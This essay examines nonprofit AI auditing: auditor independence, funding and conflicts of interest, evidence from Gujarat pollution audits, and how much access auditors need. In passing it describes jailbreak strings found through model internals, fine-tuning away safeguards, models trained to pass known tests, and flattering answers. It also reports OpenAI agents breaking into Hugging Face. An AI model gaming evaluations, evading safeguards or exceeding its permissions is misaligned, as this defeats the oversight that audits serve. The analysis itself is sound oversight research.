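# Nonprofit AI auditing: the tools independent auditors build and how far their audits establish accountability

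## What an AI audit is and how it is supposed to produce accountability

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and it is meant to have consequences. AI systems now rank job applicants, estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend, choose which posts people see and answer questions on almost any subject. Their makers usually keep the inner workings secret, and people turned down by such a system can rarely find out why. Auditors try to find out on their behalf. Some auditors work for the company that built the system, and some sell audits as a service. Others are journalists, academics, regulators or nonprofits who pick their own targets. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) listed 189 organisations that audited AI systems or did closely related work.

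ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom in the United States, carried out a much-cited audit of risk scores that a company called Northpointe sold for use in criminal justice. It found that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The investigation had an outside examiner, a named system, an expectation (that errors should not fall more heavily on one race) and a public purpose. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) includes much the same elements in its definition of an audit. Its review of computing research from 2018 to 2022 excluded papers that measured fairness in the abstract and could not lead to a judgement on a concrete system, and found 341 papers that qualified. Among those that examined products, models or algorithms, only 14% of the abstracts contained the word "accountability".

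### Evaluation, red-teaming, certification and impact assessment

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does, without a judgement on the result. It may form part of an audit, and *Audit Cards* (2025) uses the word for the assessment that an auditor runs on the model during the audit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit, once ran Amazon's face-recognition product on photographs of members of Congress, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. That count was the result of the evaluation, and Amazon and the ACLU disagreed about what to make of it. Amazon objected that the ACLU should have used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting of 80%, which police departments were likely to use too. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic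 Auditing and Social Justice*, conclude from the exchange that auditors should test systems as people actually use them. An auditor has to take a position on whether a test meets that standard, which an evaluator can leave open.

Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving instructions for a weapon. Twitter ran a public contest on a similar principle in 2021, when it released the code that cropped users' images and paid prizes to people who could demonstrate bias in it. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it does not establish how often the failure happens in ordinary use or whether the system is acceptable despite it.

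Certification is a formal decision, by a body with recognised authority, that a system or organisation meets a fixed set of requirements. The European Union's AI Act provides for certification of certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people by their faces or fingerprints. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that an independent "notified body" examines the technical documentation and the way the developer built the system, then decides whether the system complies. ProPublica could publish a damning audit, but it had no authority to grant or refuse certification.

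An impact assessment is broader and more open-ended than an audit. The assessor asks how a system might affect people and what trade-offs its release involves. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that the organisation that builds or uses the system normally does the assessment itself. Sometimes it commissions an outsider, as Facebook did in 2018 when it engaged Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit consultancy, to assess the human-rights effects of its presence in Myanmar.

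Sources draw these distinctions differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit rules, treats conformity assessment and certification as types of audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "audit" for examining processes and "evaluation" for examining products.

### From housing tests to model safety

Algorithm auditing grew out of field studies of discrimination rather than accountancy. In the 1940s and 1950s, as Vecchione, Barocas and Levy recount, American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. The law did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuading people with evidence. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers went through the process of looking for a home, so that researchers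 could compare how agents and landlords treated Black and white applicants. Later researchers used written applications instead of testers. In one well-known study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés, four to each employer, and the résumés with Black-sounding names received markedly fewer replies.

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. They opened with SABRE, a flight-booking system that its owner, American Airlines, had quietly tuned to list its own flights first. US regulators responded in 1984 by requiring the operators of such systems to disclose their sorting criteria. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work for a modern platform, because its behaviour depends on personal data as much as on code, and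 even experts cannot predict it by reading the code. They preferred to submit test cases and record the results, as the housing testers had done. Only one of the five designs they described relied on reading the code. In the others, researchers would collect records from ordinary users, send automated queries, create simulated accounts, or recruit people to act as testers. Housing researchers had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an algorithm auditor would usually investigate a single company and could expect "organized and powerful corporate opposition".

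Lawmakers then adopted the term. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them of very large online platforms. Writers on model safety, the field that deals with the dangers of general-purpose AI models, borrowed more from financial auditing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged, secure access to check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, extend the idea to whole companies. Their auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify what the makers of the most capable models say about safety and security, and to judge the companies' systems and practices against relevant standards.

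These two traditions have opposite weaknesses. A housing tester didn't need the landlord's permission but saw only what any applicant would see. The kind of auditor Brundage and colleagues describe sees far more, but only if the company agrees to grant access or a law requires it to.

The term "algorithmic audit" is still used loosely. Vecchione and colleagues observed in 2021 that it had come to mean almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of complete AI systems and found that about two-thirds proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one.

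### Who audits, and who pays

AI researchers commonly classify audits by the auditor's relation to the target. In the version that Costanza-Chock and colleagues use, a first-party audit is done by the company's own staff. In a rare case where the public learned the result, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. A second-party audit is done by a contractor, as when the consultancy ORCAA examined the job-screening company HireVue. A third-party audit is done by an organization with no contractual tie to the target, and ProPublica's audit is the standard example.

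Audits by outsiders become problematic when the audited company pays for them. Pymetrics, another job-screening company, had academics audit its product and promoted the result as a "third-party audit". Researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue drew criticism for misrepresenting ORCAA's findings and for making readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the report.

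The boundary is harder to hold because sources define the terms differently. ISO's definition, as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, counts customers and others with an interest in the organisation as second-party auditors. It counts independent certification bodies as third parties, even though the companies they certify commonly pay them. An outside firm that a company hires to examine its AI may therefore be "third-party" to ISO, "second-party" to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, and "external" in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which reserves "third-party" for auditors the target has not hired. Birhane and colleagues class every auditor under contract as "internal", including the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act. Raji and colleagues give the Myanmar assessment as an example of a third-party audit, but it would be internal under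 the definition in the later paper by Birhane and colleagues, which Deborah Raji also co-wrote.

In the strict sense, a third-party audit is done by a body outside both the organisation being audited and its contractual partners, so it is debatable whether an auditor paid by that organisation qualifies. The terms of the work matter more than the label. Raji and colleagues warn that if a company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few obligations afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from an internal one. Brundage and colleagues are more willing to work with private auditors paid by the companies they audit, provided the auditors disclose financial ties and follow rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but they too want other ways of paying auditors.

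### What accountability requires

Accountability means having to answer for a system's effects to someone who can impose consequences. Much of the AI literature draws on the definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Under this definition, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For Bovens, the consequences need only be possible, and they need not be legal, since public disgrace can count. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition to AI and states, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability."

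On this definition, publishing a finding does not by itself establish accountability. Suppose a nonprofit posts a report showing that a company's product discriminates. Nobody has obliged the company to explain itself, no particular body is questioning it, and it faces no consequences if it stays silent. Bovens makes this point about transparency in general, which gives a forum information but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. Publicity can still push a company to respond. Kun includes it among the means by which outside groups hold developers to account, and a company that fears its customers, its investors or a prosecutor has reason to respond to a bad headline. However, the report must reach people whose reaction the company cannot safely ignore.

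Nonprofit auditors seldom have powers of their own, so their position resembles that of the public audit offices Bovens describes, which can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually leave enforcement to parliament.

### The argument in six premises

The claim that audits make the developers and users of AI accountable rests on six premises:

1. The auditor is independent, and can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion.
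2. The auditor has access to enough of the system, its data and its use to support that conclusion.
3. The measurement is valid: the tests capture the harm or property that the conclusion is about.
4. A standard exists that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones.
5. The findings reach a recipient with power to demand an answer and impose consequences.
6. Change results, in the system or in the organisation's conduct, wherever the findings call for it.

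Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, stress several of the same conditions. The sixth premise requires more than Bovens does, since for Bovens an actor is accountable once consequences are possible. It is included because, for Kun, sanctions are a tool for steering future behaviour, so Kun's model of accountability ends with an update to the AI. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, similarly describes external auditors as seeking a material change such as a product update or a recall.

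An invented case shows how the premises depend on one another. A benefits agency pays 50,000 households, including 10,000 single-parent families. It buys a model that scores each household for likely fraud, and it suspends payments to those with high scores while investigators check their claims. In one year the model flags 1,000 single-parent households and 1,000 others. Investigators confirm fraud in 150 cases in each group. The other 1,700 households did nothing wrong and went weeks without money.

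Suppose first that the vendor commissions the audit, chooses the question and approves the text. The vendor asks whether the model finds fraud more often than random checks would. The auditor correctly reports that it does, but the report contains nothing about the households that lost their payments by mistake. Critics call this use of a narrow audit "audit washing".

A nonprofit with no tie to the vendor asks the better question of whether the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. But the agency hands over only the files of flagged households. In those files, 15% of the single parents and 15% of the others had committed fraud, so the model appears to treat both groups equally. If the nonprofit also knew how many households of each kind the model had scored, it could work out that the model wrongly flagged 850 of 10,000 single-parent households (8.5%) and 850 of 40,000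 others (about 2.1%).

The agency might instead let the nonprofit run the model on a set of complete sample records. Real records have gaps. In this example, single parents change jobs often and send in payslips late, and the model treats a missing payslip as a warning sign. The test finds no disparity because no payslips are missing from the sample. According to Davis and colleagues, aviation auditors guard against this kind of mistake by testing at the level where a fault would arise, so they test the whole system to find system-wide faults.

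Suppose the nonprofit obtains the full records and establishes the gap between 8.5% and 2.1%. The agency replies that a flag indicates the same 15% chance of fraud for everyone, and that fairness requires this. Both calculations are correct. The auditor can report a breach only if a law, a contract or an accepted norm sets out which calculation applies and how large a gap is too large.

If a rule against such gaps does exist, the finding still has to reach someone who will enforce it. The official who bought the model may thank the auditors and do nothing. A court or a legislative committee could summon that official and stop the suspensions. Even then, the committee may hold a hearing and take no further action, or the agency may replace the model with another that treats late payslips the same way.

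The claim needs all six premises, so it can be weak even if each premise is fairly strong. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, all six would hold in only about one case in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In practice the premises are not independent. A court that can punish the agency can also order it to release its records, so a powerful recipient may make up for a lack of access. An auditor who depends on the agency's goodwill may lose access, the choice of tests and the freedom to publish all at once.

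## Nonprofit auditors and their independence

A nonprofit has no owners to enrich, which makes it appealing as an auditor for an industry with so much money at stake. But nonprofit status mainly restricts what an organisation may do with its surplus. An audited company can still gain influence through donations, the choice of auditor, staff members' previous jobs or approval of the report.

### What the nonprofits do

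Some nonprofits investigate systems that are already in use, often without the operator's cooperation. Eticas Foundation does this with the communities a system affects, such as people whose benefits or police protection depend on it. Gemma Galdon-Clavell founded Eticas in 2012 as a research and development organisation, and it added the nonprofit in 2023. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studies the algorithms of large online platforms. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American advocacy nonprofit, is known for Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis software. Raji and colleagues point out that before Gender Shades, the US government's regular test of face recognition had failed to measure differences between demographic groups.

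Other nonprofits test the most capable general-purpose models, usually with the developer's help. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It is a tax-exempt charity incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Privacy Notice*. Transluce, a research laboratory, specialises in testing models by examining their internal computations as well as their answers.

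AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) and ForHumanity work on the rules for audits and leave the auditing to others. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. He described it as a think tank in an interview for Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. ForHumanity, an American charity, writes audit criteria and trains people to apply them.

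Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It had operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. The new company bought the intellectual property it needed from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation, and raised money from investors. To protect the mission, it reserved one of three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, with a second to be reserved once the board grows to six. It also set up a product arm, which is starting with tools for monitoring AI agents.

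Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, counting government institutes. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20, while the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent.

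### Who gives the money

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its earlier practice on employee donations was less strict. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's 2024 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, is consistent with its account. Contributions made up 99.7% of its $13.6 million in revenue, and it earned nothing from services, which rules out audit fees for that year. However, the total for contributions doesn't show who the donors were.

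Developers give METR free use of their models. METR discloses that it relies on "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units companies use to measure and price model use) for evaluations, research and engineering. This support involves no money, but a company could withdraw it.

AVERI accepts gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, provided they are not executives, while METR treats such gifts as a conflict of interest. Brundage called these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability. The gifts pose less of a risk to AVERI because it does not judge companies itself, but it does advise on how auditors should judge them. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Kahn lists among its donors the grantmaker Coefficient Giving; the nonprofit Fathom; Geoff Ralston,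 the former head of the start-up investor Y Combinator; and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. The insurer has its own interest in auditing because it also writes standards, and Brundage said it values auditing as a way to check compliance with them.

Depending on a few foundations can also make an evaluator look less independent. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that measures AI progress and does not audit companies. Its *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from a single donor, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 alone. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces evaluators' funding back to billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators got their money from a charity with the same backers. He anticipates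 the reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and answers that he objects to the structure and how the public will see it, whatever any individual intends. On that view, METR can keep its promise about company money and still fail to persuade outsiders that it is independent.

### Who chooses the auditor and who publishes

An auditor that takes no money from a company may still need the company's permission to examine it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine and do not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic both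 wrote them and chose the organisations that meet them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, describe the same pressure across the field. Developers take part voluntarily, and an evaluator needs their goodwill to test the next model, so the evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would end the relationship. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI "informal" and said it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments that third-party evaluators ought to have.

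METR also helps companies write the safety policies that define when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes this support alongside plans to assess the risk that each company poses. An adviser that also assesses its clients may have to judge arrangements it helped to design, even if it is unpaid. Accountants call this a self-review threat. Groups such as Eticas Foundation and AI Forensics largely avoid it because they pick their own targets, although they still have to find a donor for each investigation.

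An auditor's freedom to publish depends more on its contract than on its legal form. Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but such openness is not yet the norm. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers and evaluators usually negotiate each contract in private, and the public sometimes never learns who the evaluator was. Under those terms, even a charity that takes no company money could be unable to report what it found. Insiders have even less protection. Raji and colleagues write that Google blocked members of its AI ethics staff from publishing criticism of large language models and dismissed them.

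### Who does the work

Personal ties caused the most public dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. That September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

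METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Neither point settles whether someone with such a close family tie to the field's leading figures should lead this kind of investigation. METR's critics think other professions have a clear answer to this question. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

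AEF-1 was supposed to deal with conflicts like these. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, searched the 19-page standard for gaps. The standard's checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on an evaluation, but not those who left such a job last month or may start one next month. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

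Bak-Coleman found cases in which the checklist did not show an evaluator's ties to the company being evaluated. During METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's planned sale of shares, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the checklist in that report does not mention his earlier job. METR had announced Cunningham's background when it hired him, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, but a reader who relies on the checklist alone will miss both facts.

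Competitors also have an interest in the result. AEF-1 bars an evaluator from being controlled by the company it evaluates, but has no equally firm rule on control by that company's rivals. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire. He compares the AEF-1 rule with that of two American heart associations, which let panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

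Companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community and that people from the frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluate models. They have a point, since a rule that excluded everyone with a friend or former employer in the industry would exclude most people able to do the job. But the shortage of specialists only explains the conflicts of interest and doesn't reduce them. It is a better reason to keep conflicted specialists out of the final judgement than to ignore the conflicts.

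### Evidence from pollution auditors in Gujarat

No experiment has varied who chooses and pays an AI auditor. The closest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high potential to pollute to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences if their reports proved inaccurate.

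Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
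- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with these back-checks.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, although a proper audit cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some of the measurements. Under the new system, auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit.

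Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The figures were worse for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of plants, though only 19% were in that range. A reading just below the limit counts as compliant and attracts less suspicion than an implausibly low one.

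The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass, a drop of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one. Average pollution at those plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut back. The dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants. Gujarat formally adopted the reforms in January 2015.

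The trial tested the four features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues offer some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped in the second year. They also caution that the findings may not apply to other sectors. The research summary, however, calls it reasonable to assume that an adapted version would produce similar results in other audit markets.

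The most instructive result for AI is that auditors who worked under both systems told the truth more often when the plant could neither dismiss nor pay them. They had the same training and scruples at every plant, so the result weakens any argument for trusting an auditor because of its good character, including the argument that it is a charity with a public mission.

The rest of the package is harder to transfer. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. A second team can rerun an AI test, but Brundage and colleagues warn that small differences in set-up or model version can change the result substantially, so a mismatch would not prove that the first team had been careless or dishonest. Few AI harms have an agreed limit, and no regulator is prepared to enforce one by cutting off a developer's electricity. Random assignment also needs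 interchangeable auditors, which a field of specialists does not have. The new payment rule would do little for METR, which already takes no fees. Developers can influence METR by controlling access to their next model, so the equivalent reform would have someone else decide who gets access.

### Proposals for paying, assigning and supervising auditors

Several proposals for AI adopt parts of the Gujarat package. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would select and pay the assessors, so no assessor would be paid directly by the company it examined. The plan also requires assessors to rotate after a set period and gives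 them a protected way to report interference. Its weakness is that companies would join voluntarily, at least at first, and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would start the fund. A company unhappy with the assessors could withdraw its money.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would give the government a larger role, through a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This comes closest to the Gujarat system because companies could no longer choose a lenient auditor. But the fee is opt-in, whereas the plants in Gujarat had no choice. Assignment would be much less effective if developers could leave whenever they disliked their auditor.

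Neither proposal does much about personal ties, which call for rules on who may work on an audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They would also bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. Where a long cooling-off period would leave too few experts, they suggest that a recent employee could work on a narrow technical task under someone else's lead. This would be reasonable for a case like Cunningham's, but it would not help with a marriage or a friendship, because waiting does not remove those ties.

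Brundage and colleagues also consider capping the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. Other professions often set the cap at 10% or 15% of annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that an AI auditor might struggle to find enough clients to stay below that. Another option is for insurers to pay for audits, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. Brundage and colleagues do not endorse any payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives.

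A supervisor of auditors could enforce all of these rules. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It inspects financial auditors' work and can punish them. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the board could inspect produced better audits than those it was not allowed to inspect, who mostly audited foreign companies. They want a similar board for AI that could decide whether auditors must rotate and whether they may sell other services to the companies they audit. They say the evidence on rotation is mixed because a new auditor brings a new perspective but lacks the previous auditor's knowledge of the company.

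Supervision does not remove the conflict of interest when the company still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that, even with the board in place, inspections of financial auditors have repeatedly found inattention to detail and box-ticking. Gujarat's results suggest that checks on accuracy work well when someone other than the company also appoints the auditor, but the trial did not test either measure alone. The most promising design for AI would therefore combine compulsory participation, an outside body that assigns and pays the auditor, and a second body that repeats some of the work. None of the proposals yet has the legal force to make a reluctant developer take part.

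### The case for commercial auditors

Supporters of commercial auditing argue that companies can grow to meet demand more easily than nonprofits. Apollo Research said that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expects safety for frontier AI to become a large market, which a company can raise capital to serve. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in established industries. Koivula and Tlaie want to keep companies from paying assessors directly, but they also call donations unpredictable and too small for the task. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms to take on some of the audits, and told Kahn that an audit team might combine their staff with security testers, academics and people from the safety nonprofits.

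Established firms also bring professional accreditation and liability. Accreditation gives customers some assurance that an auditor is competent, and the risk of losing it gives the auditor a reason to be careful. Raji and colleagues found accreditation in every audit system they surveyed where the audited organisation chooses and pays a third-party auditor. Liability works similarly, because a contract or professional rule can make an auditor pay if it leaks secrets or signs off negligent work, and a large firm has more assets to pay with than a small charity. Some commercial evaluators also criticise the content of existing tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi of a "performance-only view" that leaves out how often models write vulnerable code and how much their answers vary.

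These are real advantages, and a charity that audits for a fee could share some of them. The main danger is that a commercial firm usually has other things to sell. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave the firm two reasons to keep the client happy. Raji and colleagues cite a similar pattern in car emissions testing, where private stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Apollo could face the same temptation if it sells its monitoring tools to developers whose models it evaluates. A licence is not enough to keep an auditor honest either, since the firms that filed the false readings in Gujarat were private companies that could have lost their certificates.

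## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor with no conflict of interest can still reach the wrong conclusion if it has too little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a company can grant: ways of working with the model, information about it, and time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

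### From public use to company records

Any customer can audit a released product to some extent, for example by checking how a chatbot responds to someone who asks about suicide. This kind of testing cannot establish what the underlying model is able to do, because the company's filters may block the response and its usage limits may keep the auditor from collecting enough responses for a reliable statistic. Testing after release also comes too late to keep a dangerous model off the market. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) adds that chatbots are harder to watch than social media, since testers need an account and cannot see what the model tells other people.

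With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and reads the outputs but sees nothing in between. Ordinary use is a limited form of this access, and a company can offer a fuller one by opening a special connection before release. An auditor with black-box access can test whether a hiring model gives different scores to two applications that differ only in the name, but cannot determine whether the developer knew about the difference or took reasonable care to prevent it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because the evidence comes directly from the system, the same test works on rival products, and an auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen.

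Some companies also give auditors partial access, which may include reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers) or a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues count both as extended black-box access and reserve "grey-box" for data from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With partial access, auditors can tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the skill or because it declined to try, but they cannot settle why it behaved as it did. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions, and a reasoning trace may have the same defect.

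White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's parameters and internal computations, and fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can reveal whether a dangerous ability remains after safety training. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safeguards of large language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples. But an auditor with white-box access still cannot tell from the model whether a manager overruled a warning before release.

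Answering that question requires non-public information, such as internal test results, training data, records of decisions and interviews with staff. These can show whether a company knew of a flaw and what it did about it. Training data can also reveal problems that nobody had noticed. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found images of child abuse and other illegal or hateful content in widely used datasets. Company records cannot show how the finished system treats the people who use it, and the company may leave out embarrassing documents.

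The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues suggest a scale. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A model with significantly greater abilities would call for access to some internal data and substantial information. White-box access with comprehensive information would suit a leap in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result.

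### Is black-box access enough?

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on black-box access, as far as the public knew. They argue that such audits cannot be rigorous. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and harmless answers to those don't show that the model will respond harmlessly to others. The choice of prompts also biases the result, and a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. The auditor also cannot tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a separate filter.

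With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's parameters to calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use the results to guide the search for failures. This often finds strings of apparent nonsense that break a model's safeguards and that no human tester would think to type. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and then trying the same strings on the closed models.

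White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare example answers, but with white-box access, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones based on the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the difference, so it is unlikely to adapt its answers to users' politics.

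Casper and colleagues concede that hand-written prompts remain among the most effective attacks on language models, and that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. But an auditor with white-box access can also run every black-box test, so their case for access does not depend on the newer methods always being better. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which stood to gain from wider access. Google took the opposite view when it lobbied on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

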